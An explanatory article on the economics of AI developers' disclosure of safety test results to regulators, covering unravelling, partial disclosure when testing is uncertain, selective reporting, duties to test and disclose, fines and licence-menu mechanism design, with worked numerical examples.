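# Disclosure of AI Safety Test Results to Regulators

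## Why silence from a developer is hard to read

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop large AI models and test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A regulator, meaning here any public authority responsible for overseeing the risks of these models, usually knows only what the developer reports. To get test results, governments can wait for developers to publish them voluntarily, require reports by law, open investigations, test the models themselves or rely on outside auditors. Whichever they choose, they have to decide how to interpret a developer's silence, since the developer may have found something alarming or may never have looked.

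Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power used in training. A safety test measures whether a model can or will do serious harm, or whether its safeguards hold. To test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, a developer might give it several hundred questions of the kind a specialist faces when growing or altering a dangerous virus, ask experts to mark the answers, and compare the score with that of trained biologists. If the model does as well as the biologists, it could give people without that training much of the expertise they lack.

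The regulator wants to know whether the developer ran the test, what the result was, and how good the test was. A true answer about the result can mislead if the test was poor. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns about developers that publish results only for a model with its safeguards on. Such a model may refuse most questions about viruses and look harmless, but a user who gets round the safeguards with a prompt known as a jailbreak would have access to its full abilities. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for bringing published test results into a common format, cautions that developers may present complete documentation as if it were proof of a rigorous test. The system also leaves open whether a given score is safe enough, because that depends on the jurisdiction and the use.

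The developer knows something relevant that the regulator does not, which economists call an information asymmetry. For any given test, an untested developer did not run it, a passed developer ran it and got a good result, and a failed developer ran it and got a bad one. If each kind of developer sends a different message, the regulator can tell them apart, which economists call separation. If different kinds send the same message, they are pooling. For example, a failed developer and an untested one can both publish a system card (the document, also called a model card, that describes a model's tests and safeguards) that does not mention the virus test, and the regulator cannot tell from the card which is which.

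### The argument that everyone discloses

According to a well-known argument in economics, this pooling should not last. Grossman (1981) published a version of it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981) published another in *Good News and Bad News*. Both wrote about sellers and buyers, but Milgrom also named a regulated firm and its regulator as another case.

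Suppose that every developer has run the same safety test and that the regulator knows this. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a higher score means a safer model. Each developer can publish its true score or stay silent, and wants the regulator's estimate of its score to be as high as possible. If only developers above 90 publish at first, the silent ones have scores between 0 and 90, so the regulator's best estimate for any of them is 45. Every silent developer above 45 then does better by publishing. Once they have, the remaining silent developers have scores between 0 and 45, and the estimate drops to 22.5. Those above 22.5 now want to publish too, and the estimate drops to 11.25. This process, which economists call unravelling, has no stopping point above zero, because the highest-scoring silent developer is always above the silent group's average and so gains by publishing.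 Smith runs the same steps with students' grade averages in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

The developers do not have to go through these rounds one after another. Grossman gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or say something vague, but may not lie. If the seller is silent, a buyer can infer at once that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer can take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The buyer needs no past experience with the seller to work this out. Milgrom describes the buyer as extremely sceptical, and the seller's best response to such scepticism is to disclose everything.

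If this held for AI developers, a law requiring them to report results would add nothing to a ban on lying. So the argument's assumptions matter a good deal.

Drawing conclusions from a developer's silence requires verifiable evidence, meaning a result that the developer can withhold but cannot fake, and that others can check once it is disclosed. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes the sender of such evidence as free to withhold part of the truth but unable to share anything false. A weight measured on a scale easily meets this standard, but a safety score meets it only if the regulator can inspect the test records or rerun the test.

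For every developer to publish, disclosure must also do the developer no harm. Suppose publishing sets a developer back the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because the report reveals methods that competitors could use. Then every developer scoring below 20 stays silent, even if the regulator knows that all of them have tested. These silent developers average 10. A developer scoring exactly 20 gains nothing by publishing, because the loss would leave it with the same 10 points. The economists Jovanovic and Verrecchia worked out this kind of case in the early 1980s.

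The argument also depends on the regulator being sceptical of silence, and people are often less sceptical than it requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which senders chose whether to reveal what they knew to receivers. Senders revealed good news and held back bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, so they held back about as much as they could get away with. A regulator's professional staff may do better than the players did, but they see few frontier models and seldom learn afterwards what a silent developer knew, so they get little of the feedback that would teach them.

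Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the further assumptions that quality lies along a single, well-defined dimension and that the range of quality on offer is public knowledge. Both are doubtful for frontier models, because a model can be safe with respect to viruses but dangerous with respect to computer intrusion, and nobody knows in advance how the next generation's scores will be distributed. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which reports an experiment on markets for AI systems, assumes that unravelling is incomplete in these markets because suppliers can point to flattering test results and say little about safety risks.

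The remaining condition, and the most important for safety tests, is that the regulator must be certain that the developer has a result to disclose. Grossman states that his buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Milgrom acknowledges that this kind of assumption is strong. In his model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that someone might study a salesman whose amount of information the buyer cannot check, but he did not pursue the idea there.

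### When the regulator does not know who has tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the firm's future earnings. One answer in that line of work is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this answer in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. In their account, silence may mean that the manager knows nothing or knows something bad, and this doubt is enough to make disclosure partial.

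To see why, we can put an AI developer in the manager's place and suppose that every tested developer publishes its score. Only untested developers are then silent, and because they have no score to hide, the regulator gives them the overall average of 50. But a developer with a score of 10 can then stay silent and get 50 as well, so full disclosure cannot last. General silence cannot last either, because developers with scores above 50 would want to publish. Instead, tested developers with good scores publish, and those with bad scores hide among the untested. Smith proves that there is exactly one resting point of this kind, and that it always lies below the overall average.

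A developer can show a regulator a test result, but no document can prove that it never ran a test. A developer that has run none therefore cannot clear itself, even if it would like to. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as the common theme of Dye's paper and several later ones: unravelling fails when the receiver is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none.

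### The example in numbers

Suppose scores are still spread evenly from 0 to 100, but only a share q of developers have run the test. The regulator knows q but not which developers have run it. It assumes that untested models are, on average, as safe as tested ones, so their average score would be 50 if they were tested.

Call the regulator's estimate for a silent developer S. A tested developer publishes if its score is above S and stays silent if its score is below. Two groups are therefore silent:

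- untested developers, who make up a share 1 − q of all developers and average 50;
- failed developers, meaning in this example those with a score below S. Because scores are evenly spread, they make up a share q × S/100 of all developers, and they average S/2.

A regulator that reasons correctly sets S equal to the average of the whole silent group:

S = [50(1 − q) + (qS/100)(S/2)] ÷ [(1 − q) + qS/100]

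Multiply both sides by the bottom line and collect the terms:

qS²/200 + (1 − q)S − 50(1 − q) = 0

Write s for S/100 and divide by 50:

qs² + 2(1 − q)s − (1 − q) = 0

The positive solution of this quadratic equation is s = [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)] ÷ q. It becomes simpler with r for the square root of 1 − q. The top line is then r − r², or r(1 − r). The bottom line, q, equals 1 − r², or (1 − r)(1 + r). The factor 1 − r cancels and leaves

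S = 100r/(1 + r)

The general condition that Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, take from Jung and Kwon gives the same answer when disclosure is free and the scores are evenly spread. (Readers who look up either Smith or Bertomeu and colleagues should note that their letters p and q stand for the share of managers *without* information.)

| Share of developers that tested (q) | Estimate for a silent developer (S) | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
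|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.7 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

With 1,000 developers and q = 0.5, 500 are untested, about 207 have tested and stay silent, and about 293 publish. The regulator gives all 707 silent developers an estimate of 41.4. Those that tested average only 20.7, so they gain 20.7 points on average from staying silent. The untested ones average 50, so they lose 8.6 points on average. The estimate is correct for the silent group as a whole but wrong for nearly every developer in it, and the untested developers' losses offset the gains of those that hid poor results.

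As more developers test, silence looks worse and fewer failed developers can benefit from it. When q approaches 1, the estimate falls to 0 and unravelling returns, but slowly. With nine in ten developers tested, one with a score of 20 still does better by staying silent. About two thirds of the silent developers are then hiding something, so a regulator that treated every silent developer as a failure would be wrong about the other third.

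News from outside can sometimes expose a hidden result. Jung and Kwon point out that if investors learn bad news independently, a manager may disclose information to show that matters are less bad than they fear, which reveals that the manager had it all along. Suppose a developer with a score of 35 has kept silent because the regulator then estimates its score at 41.4. Outside researchers find a weakness in the model, and the regulator's estimate drops to 20. The developer now gains by publishing the 35, but the date on the test records shows how long it has had the result.

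Real managers often disclose bad news, which the simple theory says they should never do. Bertomeu and colleagues find a substantial amount of such disclosure in a sample of companies' earnings forecasts. They explain it by costs and benefits of disclosure that differ between firms and that investors cannot see. Smith mentions reputation and the fear of lawsuits as reasons to disclose bad news. An AI developer may likewise publish a poor result because it expects to deal with the same regulator for years. The example leaves out these considerations and shows what happens when a developer cares only about the regulator's present estimate. It also treats q as fixed, although a disclosure rule can change how many developers choose to test.

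### Claims that cost nothing and signals that cost a lot

The discussion so far assumes that a developer can hide its score but cannot lie about it. Much of what companies tell regulators, however, is cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check, so they may be false. Grossman's example is a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." A developer might similarly say, "we take safety very seriously and our model is safe." A developer that failed the test can write that as easily as one that passed. If all developers want the regulator's estimate of their score to be as high as possible, all of them will write it, and a sensible regulator will learn nothing from it. Cheap talk conveys more when the two sides partly want the same thing. Ali and colleagues cite a study of bargaining over policy in which it could sort senders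 into at most two groups.

A developer that passed a safety test has evidence for its claim, but one that never ran the test can offer only its word. A developer that failed can also say, "We did not run that test."

In costly signalling, the sender does something expensive that would be more expensive, or less worthwhile, for a sender with worse news. The standard example, which Milgrom recalls in his introduction, is the economist Michael Spence's account of higher education. Talented workers buy more education, so employers can recognise them by it without checking their talent directly. For a developer, the nearest equivalent might be a binding promise to pay for any harm the model causes. A developer that knows its model is dangerous would expect to pay out more often, so the promise would cost it more. Grossman analyses warranties of this sort for products whose quality a seller cannot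 prove, and finds that buyers should distrust any seller who offers less than a full warranty.

The comparison to a car warranty has limits. A warranty works because the maker can afford to replace the car, but no company could compensate the victims of a large biological attack. A costly signal also conveys confidence, which a developer can have without running any tests. The regulator might learn that the developer believes its model is safe and still not know whether it has evidence for that belief.

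### Hiding a bad result behind a good one

A developer that fails a safety test can report selectively instead of staying silent. It can run several tests, or several versions of one test, and publish only the favourable results. The developer then appears to have passed, because every published number is true and a regulator can verify each one.

A developer can raise its reported score by repeating a test and disclosing only the best result. Suppose the score depends on luck alone, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. A single run gives 80 or more 20 per cent of the time, while the best of four runs does so about 59 per cent of the time and averages 80. Real tests measure something besides luck, so the gain would be smaller, but a developer has many choices that can move a score, such as the wording of the questions, the version of the model, the number of attempts and the rule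 for marking an answer correct. A regulator can allow for the selection if it knows that an 80 is the best of four runs, but it cannot tell this from the score alone.

Milgrom also has a version of this, in which a salesman holds several observations and the buyer has time to take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that whatever was left out is no better than the worst of what was shown, so is not fooled. But this works because the buyer knows how many observations there are.

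Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study what happens without that knowledge. They assume that the sender runs one experiment in public and may then run more in private and show only some of the results. To adapt their numerical example, suppose the regulator forbids release if it thinks the chance that the model is safe is below one third, allows a restricted release between one third and two thirds, and allows an unrestricted release above that. A public test leaves the chance at one half. The developer then privately runs a second test that shows for certain whether the model is safe, and reports the result only if it is. If the regulator is trusting, the developer risks nothing by doing this, because a good result lifts the restrictions and it can keep quiet about a bad one and still have its restricted release.

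A regulator that suspects the developer of hiding a bad second result will treat the missing result as a bad sign. This suspicion also hurts a developer that couldn't run a second test, just as it hurts one that couldn't test at all. Dai and colleagues prove that such suspicion can leave the sender (here, the developer) worse off than if it could have committed to running no further tests. The harm depends on the receiver (the regulator) being uncertain about how many extra tests were possible. If both sides know that the limit was three, for example, the sender can run three more tests, even pointless ones, and show all the results so that the receiver knows none are hidden.

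Dai and colleagues also mention a model by the economist Lou with a weaker safeguard, in which a sender that discloses one experiment must disclose every earlier one. The sender can then hide only the results that come after the last experiment it discloses. For an AI developer, this would amount to keeping a numbered log of tests that it cannot edit.

AI developers are badly placed to prove that they have disclosed all their test results. Many safety tests are computer programs that a developer can repeat overnight with small changes, so a regulator cannot assume a natural limit on how many results exist. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers may disclose selectively and proposes outside audits and independent benchmarks to address this. An independent benchmark gives the regulator one result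 that the developer did not pick, but an auditor would need the developer's own test records to learn how many other results there were.

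## What economic models say about a duty to disclose

Each developer decides whether to run a safety test, and its decision depends partly on what it will be required to do with the result. A duty to disclose requires a developer to report the results of any test it runs, but does not require it to run one. American chemicals law imposes such a duty for studies that companies already hold. Economists have asked since at least the 1980s whether this kind of duty brings out more information or less.

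### A test that costs 5 points

Suppose again that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that running the test costs a developer as much as a 5-point drop in the regulator's estimate would. Developers know nothing about their own scores before testing.

If a regulator can perfectly enforce a duty to disclose, every developer that runs a test must report the result. The regulator therefore knows that a silent developer ran no test, and gives it the overall average of 50. A developer that tests will also report 50 on average, but this leaves it with only 45 after the cost of the test. As a result, no developer tests, and the regulator receives no results.

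Suppose disclosure is voluntary and nobody has tested yet, so silence is worth 50. A developer that tests can publish a score above 50 and hide a score below it. Half the time it publishes, with an average of 75, and half the time it stays silent and gets 50. That averages 62.5, or 57.5 after the cost of the test, so the developer does better by testing. The same reasoning applies to the other developers, and as more of them test, silence is worth less, which makes testing more attractive. Once everyone has tested, silence is worth 0 and the regulator sees every score. The developers then average 45 after the cost, less than the 50 they would have had if none of them had tested, but no single developer gains by stopping.

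*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes this paradox. It assumes that testing is free and finds that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. In the example, a developer with a duty to disclose would average 50 whether it tested or not, so it would have no reason to test, and even the smallest cost would give it a reason not to. A developer that is allowed to withhold results has to test, because otherwise the regulator will suspect it of hiding something.

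The result for voluntary disclosure depends on the cost. If silence is worth S, a tested developer gets S when its score is below S and its true score otherwise, which averages 50 + S²/200. An untested developer gets S. The gain from testing is therefore

50 + S²/200 − S = (100 − S)²/200

This comes to 12.5 points when nobody else tests (S = 50) and 50 points when everybody else does (S = 0). Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, solved the same problem for firms testing their products. Converted to the 100-point scale, the solution looks like this:

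| Cost of the test | What developers do under voluntary disclosure | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | All test | Every score |
| 12.5 to 50 | All test or none do, depending on what they expect of each other | Every score or nothing |
| Above 50 | None test | Nothing |

When testing costs 20, there is also a balance point between the two outcomes in the middle row. Setting (100 − S)²/200 equal to 20 gives S = 36.8. By the formula from the earlier example, silence is worth that much when about 66% of developers have tested. Failed and untested developers then pool again. But Golding shows that this kind of balance is unstable. If the share that tests slips to 60%, the gain from testing falls to 18.8, below the cost, and the remaining developers stop too. If the share rises to 70%, the gain rises to 20.9 and the others start testing.

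Pooling lasts if the cost of testing differs between developers. Suppose testing costs half of them 5 points and the other half 60, perhaps because the second group would need to hire specialists. Only the first group tests, so q = 0.5 and silence is worth 41.4, as in the earlier table. The gain from testing is then 17.2, which is more than 5 but less than 60, so neither group has a reason to switch.

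### Why the models disagree

Golding considers most of this testing wasteful. If buyers are risk-neutral, tests raise the price of some products and lower the price of others without improving the average product. This would apply to safety tests only if nobody could act on the results. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes information that can raise an item's value from information that only provides foreknowledge. Safety test results are the first kind if the regulator can stop a release or the developer can fix the model.

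Shavell concludes that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers and that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation. In his model, sellers investigate even under a duty to disclose, unlike the developers in the example. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, attribute this to his assumptions that seller and buyer know equally little at the start and that the seller has all the bargaining power. The price therefore rises by the full value of whatever the buyer can do with the information. If a test result is worth 8 points to the buyer on average, the seller collects all 8 and runs the test whenever it costs less than that, which is when the test is worth running. If sellers can hide bad results, they get an additional private gain from testing, so they also run tests that cost more than they are worth.

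Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reach a more even verdict, largely because firms in their model capture only part of the benefit of testing. Each firm makes a different product and can pay to find out how much harm it will do. This cost varies between firms, and consumers cannot see which firms have paid it. Under mandatory disclosure some firms still test, because a firm that knows the harm can set a better price. But consumers keep some of the gain. When demand is a straight line, the firm's share is half, so a test worth 8 points to society is worth only 4 to the firm, and the firm will skip it if it costs 5.

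In Polinsky and Shavell's model, more firms test their products under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, because a firm can hide bad results and because consumers suspect an untested firm of hiding them. The extra testing produces good news that consumers would not otherwise have had. But consumers also buy some dangerous products whose makers did not disclose their results, and avoid some untested products that are no worse than average. Either rule can be better overall, and Polinsky and Shavell say they could not find a simple condition that determines which.

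The case for voluntary disclosure looks weaker for frontier models than for ordinary products. The advantage Polinsky and Shavell identify is that voluntary disclosure produces more favorable information, but a regulator worried about biological weapons mostly wants the unfavorable information, because that would lead it to stop a release.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the choice of disclosure rule doesn't matter if firms are strictly liable, meaning that they pay for all the harm their products cause, however careful they were. Customers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk, so a firm gains nothing by hiding it. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to estimate its liability to set a price. Under the more common negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. Firms then take enough care to avoid paying, and disclosure works as it would with no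 liability. For AI, the strict liability result has the same limit as a warranty, since no developer could pay for a catastrophe. The result also assumes that the victims are customers, but the victims of an attack planned with a model's help might never have used the model.

The example itself also assumes that every point of the regulator's estimate is worth the same to the developer, but regulators often make a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the regulator allows a release whenever its estimate is 40 or more. Under a duty to disclose, a developer that hasn't tested gets an estimate of 50 and may release. If it tests, it gains nothing and has a 40% chance of scoring below 40 and being blocked. Now suppose the threshold is 60. The untested developer may not release, but a test gives it a 40% chance of reaching 60, so it will test if the right to release is worth enough. A duty to disclose therefore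 discourages testing most where untested models are allowed on the market by default, and may not discourage it at all where a developer has to show that its model is safe before selling it.

### Adding a duty to test

A duty to test requires the developer to run the test. If the law imposes both this duty and a duty to disclose, a developer that reports no result has broken the law, whether it hid the result or never ran the test. The regulator can act without finding out which.

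When the test costs 5, the two duties together produce the same outcome as voluntary disclosure. Every developer tests and discloses its score, and developers average 45. At a cost of 20, the duties rule out the outcome in which nobody tests because nobody else does. At a cost of 60, they force developers to run a test that none would choose to pay for, which makes sense only if the result is worth more to the public than to the developers.

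Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if the government can fully control what firms find out. They doubt that it can, and they cite American rules that required only some of the relevant tests. Bicycle makers had to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider, and did not have to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and did not have to test whether the smoke was poisonous. An AI developer required to put a fixed list of questions about viruses to its model could likewise comply without finding out what the model can do when connected to a search engine and laboratory software.

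Letting the developer choose the test creates another problem. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who start out uninformed and choose both the test and what to disclose. Simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate such a market. The paper finds that a planner could get more information and less wasteful testing by raising the standard for a certificate.

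A duty to test can also lead manufacturers to improve their products. In one of Golding's examples, put on the 100-point scale, a manufacturer can spend 1.6 points on a better production process that moves the range of quality from 0–100 to 50–100, raising the average from 50 to 75. A test costs 20.3 points and gives no answer one time in four. Without a duty to test, no manufacturer improves, because buyers cannot see the improvement without a test, and the process and test together cost 21.9 points for an expected price rise of 18.75. If the law requires the test, the manufacturer has to pay for it anyway, so spending another 1.6 points on the better process brings the expected rise of 18.75. All manufacturers then improve, and society ends up 3.1 points better off per product. But this gain is small, and if the test cost 25 points, requiring it would leave society 1.6 points worse off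 per product.

A government might not want to require the same testing of every model. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) propose that the regulator decide case by case whether to allow immediate release or require a trial in a controlled setting, and then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. They also consider a tax equal to the expected harm, but find it inadequate because developers disagree about how risky their systems are and the regulator cannot observe what each developer believes.

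### Fines for hiding a result

The models discussed so far assume that the duty to disclose is perfectly enforced. Polinsky and Shavell assume only that the state can find out, at least some of the time, whether a firm has the information. They think the state can do this where a private auditor could not, because the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

Bar-Gill and Porat point out that a voluntary disclosure rule can easily become a mandatory one. Suppose a buyer asks the seller, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the law punishes a false answer, the seller has to reveal everything. A right to stay silent protects the seller only if the seller may also dodge that question or lie in response. So a regulator that can question developers and prosecute them for lying already imposes much of a duty to disclose, along with that duty's effect on testing.

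To see what a fine does, take the case where half of all developers have tested and silence is worth 41.4. Suppose the regulator finds out about a hidden result one time in five and then imposes a fine worth 100 points. The expected fine is 20 points, so a developer hides its result only if it gains more than 20 by doing so. If t is the score below which developers hide, silence must be worth t + 20, and it must also equal the average of the silent group:

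t + 20 = (50 + t²/200) ÷ (1 + t/100)

The solution is t = 22.8, with silence worth 42.8. Out of 1,000 developers, 114 now hide a result, down from 207. These developers have the worst results, so they gain the most from hiding them. To stop them as well, the expected fine would have to reach 50 points, which at this rate of detection means a fine of 250.

Penalties for nondisclosure can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who must pay the buyer damages if someone later discovers that the seller withheld an estimate of the asset's value. The damages are a multiple of what the buyer overpaid. Over a wide range of cases, raising that multiple makes the seller disclose less often.

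Suppose the damages are two and a half times the overpayment, and the chance of discovery is again one in five. A seller who hides a result then expects to pay back only half of what it gains, so every seller who would have hidden a result without the penalty still does. Buyers know that they may receive damages, so they will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. In the example, that price rises from 41.4 to 44.9, and sellers with scores between the two now hide as well. A higher chance of discovery has the same effect, as long as that chance times the damages multiple stays below one. Dye does find one benefit, which is that sellers facing larger penalties put more effort into the asset beforehand, because a better asset is less likely to produce a result they would want to hide.

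Unlike the buyers in Dye's model, a regulator has no reason to think better of a silent developer because of a possible fine, since fines normally go to the public purse. Investors who could sue are more like those buyers, and might pay more for a silent developer's shares than they otherwise would. But as in Dye's model, a fine set in proportion to the gain from silence deters nobody until the expected fine exceeds that gain.

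Even a fine that reduces hiding can discourage developers from testing. In the earlier case where nobody has tested, silence is worth 50 and a test costs 5. Without a fine, a developer that gets a bad result can hide it and still have 50. With an expected fine of 20, hiding leaves it with only 30, so the average outcome of testing falls from 62.5 to 54.5. Subtracting the cost of the test leaves 49.5, slightly less than the 50 it would get by not testing. Testing stops being worthwhile once the expected fine exceeds about 18 points. So the fine that cut the number of hidden results from 207 to 114 would, if introduced before anyone had tested, lead developers not to test at all. Adding a legal duty to test would remove that option.

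### Repairs and hunches

Real developers can respond to a bad score by retraining the model or strengthening its safeguards, which the example does not allow. Suppose a developer with a low score can raise it to 50 by spending another 5 points, and can rerun the test for free. A bad result then leaves it with at least 45 before the cost of the test. Testing averages about 60, or 55 after that cost, which beats the 50 it would get for silence. So developers test even under a duty to disclose, as long as the repair costs less than about 18 points. This is the same figure as for the fine, because repairing the model and hiding the result both limit how much a developer can lose from a bad score. This holds only if the regulator judges the repaired model. If the regulator goes by the original score, testing yields 45 again and nobody tests.

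Bar-Gill and Porat examine repairs using the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor to find out. In their basic model, only the buyer can carry out repairs, so a survey is wasted money if its bad result stays hidden, and mandatory disclosure is the better rule. They then let the seller repair the house before the sale. If the buyer can see the repair, the buyer can infer the bad result, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. If the buyer cannot see it, voluntary disclosure leads to more surveys, and these do some good because sellers fix what they find. Sellers still spend too little on repairs, since an invisible repair does not raise the price.

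Much of the safety work on an AI model is invisible to outsiders. A developer that finds its model too helpful with virus questions can train it to refuse them before release, and outsiders would see only a model that refuses. So a test result that never reaches the regulator may still have made the model safer. But the regulator cannot tell this developer from one that saw the same result and released the model unchanged.

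Bar-Gill and Porat's other change is to assume that the seller already knows something before investigating. A homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years has a fair idea whether it is damp. Similarly, AI developers have usually watched a model train for months and tested its predecessors before they run a formal safety test.

Suppose half of all developers are confident, with scores spread evenly from 50 to 100, and the other half are worried, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 50. Each developer knows which group it is in, but the regulator does not. Under a duty to disclose, with a test that costs 5, a confident developer expects to score 75 and keep 70 after the cost of the test, so it tests. Only worried developers stay silent, so the regulator assumes a silent developer would score 25, the average for that group. A worried developer that tested would also expect to score 25 but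 would keep only 20, so it doesn't test. Half of the models are now tested, which is better than none, but they are the ones that least needed testing. Bar-Gill and Porat find the same pattern under mandatory disclosure among house owners, where those with sound houses hire surveyors to set themselves apart and those with damp houses avoid finding out.

Voluntary disclosure can lead the worried developers to test. A worried developer that tests can publish a score above 25 and hide anything lower, for an average payoff of 31.25, or 26.25 after the cost of the test. That is slightly more than the 25 it gets without testing. As more worried developers test, the payoff from silence falls, until developers publish every score. If the test cost 10 points, however, the worried developers might not test under either rule.

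When the economic model includes hunches and repairs, either rule can be more efficient. Another advantage of voluntary disclosure, according to Bar-Gill and Porat, is that silence becomes informative enough to act on. A buyer who hears nothing from the seller may decide to treat the whole house for termites without knowing whether it has any. A regulator could require every silent developer to take precautions, such as restricting who may use its AI model. That would protect the public from models that failed testing, but would unnecessarily burden some developers who had not tested theirs.

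They also propose a compromise that lets the seller stay silent until the contract is concluded but then requires the seller to reveal what the investigation found. The seller still gets the higher price, and so has more incentive to investigate than under ordinary mandatory disclosure, while the buyer learns of the damp in time to treat it. An equivalent for AI would let developers withhold results until after release. This could work for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can add safeguards later, but it would be a poor rule for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

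### Making developers stake something on their models

Every rule so far relies on developers to report what they know. A regulator could instead offer them options that are worth taking only if the model is safe, and learn from what they choose. Mechanism design is the study of such rules.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when a regulator can get companies with non-compliant models to stay out of the market voluntarily. In their framework, a company pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets a maximum price the company may charge, which depends on evidence the regulator collects by running the model, without access to its inner workings. The regulator designs the menu so that a company whose model breaks the rules cannot expect to earn back the fee under any licence, while a company whose model complies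 can expect to earn more than the fee under at least one.

Suppose a licence is worth $100 million if the model passes the regulator's test and nothing if it fails. Safe models pass 80% of the time and unsafe ones 10%. If the entry fee is $10 million, a company that knows its model is unsafe has no reason to enter, because its expected payout of $10 million only covers the fee. A company with a safe model expects a payout of $80 million. In general, to deter companies with unsafe models, the fee must be at least the largest payout multiplied by the chance that an unsafe model passes.

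The main theorem is that a menu can admit every compliant company and keep out every non-compliant one if and only if the set of test evidence patterns that the rules count as non-compliant is closed and convex. The set is closed if it includes its own boundary, and convex if any random mixture of two non-compliant patterns is also non-compliant.

If a rule lacks convexity, a company may be able to comply by mixing models that each break it. Suppose a model may answer at most 30% of dangerous questions about viruses and at most 30% of those about computer intrusion. A company has one model that answers half of the virus questions and none about intrusion, and another that does the reverse, so both break the rule. If the company sends each request to one of the two at random, its service answers 25% of each kind and complies, although neither model has become safer. The regulator could count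 all such mixtures as non-compliant, but it would then have to reject an honest company whose single model answers 25% of each kind, because the evidence would be identical.

This is a problem for checklists, in which a model fails if it fails any one item. Singh and colleagues show that a checklist may be unenforceable even if each item is enforceable alone. They suggest using a weighted average instead. In the example, a 30% limit on the sum of the two rates would catch both models and the mixture, since the sum is 50% for all three. However, the regulator would no longer have a separate limit for each danger.

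The experiments in the paper are small. In one, a company mixed three banned patterns of evidence in equal parts. The company got a valuable licence when the regulator checked the mixture against each banned pattern separately, but not when the regulator checked it against all mixtures of those patterns. In another, two image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds, and the regulator wanted to exclude models that relied on the background of the photograph. The value of the compliant classifier's licence grew to the earnings cap of 250, while the other's never covered the fee of 15. It is much harder to measure whether a frontier model could help with a weapon, and the mathematics assumes that a usable measurement exists.

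The framework also assumes that a company knows what evidence its own model will produce, but a developer that has not tested its model does not know this. Suppose a developer thinks its model is as likely to be safe as not. With a fee of $10 million, it expects to earn $45 million from the licence, so entering without testing yields an expected profit of $35 million. Spending $5 million on a private test first, and entering only if the model is safe, yields an expected $30 million, so the developer does not test. With a fee of $30 million, entering without testing yields $15 million and testing first yields $20 million. A small fee keeps out only companies that already know their models are unsafe, whereas the larger fee gives this developer a reason to test before entering.

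Other proposals rely on the same principle. *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction that rewards companies for taking part and for deploying compliant models. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, the economist Roland Fryer objects to current laws, arguing that regulators cannot observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that developers know this and act strategically. Fryer reports working with companies that dropped hiring algorithms because they were not worth the legal risk, even though they had produced more meritocratic results than human judgment alone.

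Fryer proposes instead that each company choose from a menu of regulatory tracks. The menu might have an audit track, where a company opens its records to a certified auditor and otherwise faces light rules, and a liability track, where it keeps its records closed but pays for all the harm it causes. Suppose the audit track costs a company with a safe model 5 points and one with a dangerous model 100, because the auditor will find the danger. The liability track costs them 10 and 60 points, respectively. The safe company picks the audit and the dangerous one picks liability, so each company's choice reveals what it knows about its model's safety.

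A developer that has not tested its model, and puts the chance of danger at one half, expects to lose 52.5 points under the audit and 35 under liability, so it chooses liability, as do companies that know their models are dangerous. Testing would let it switch to the audit track if the result was good, but this would save it only 2.5 points on average, less than the test's cost of 5, so it does not test. The regulator can therefore identify the developers whose models passed, but cannot tell a failed test from no test.

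## Safety reports that developers publish by choice

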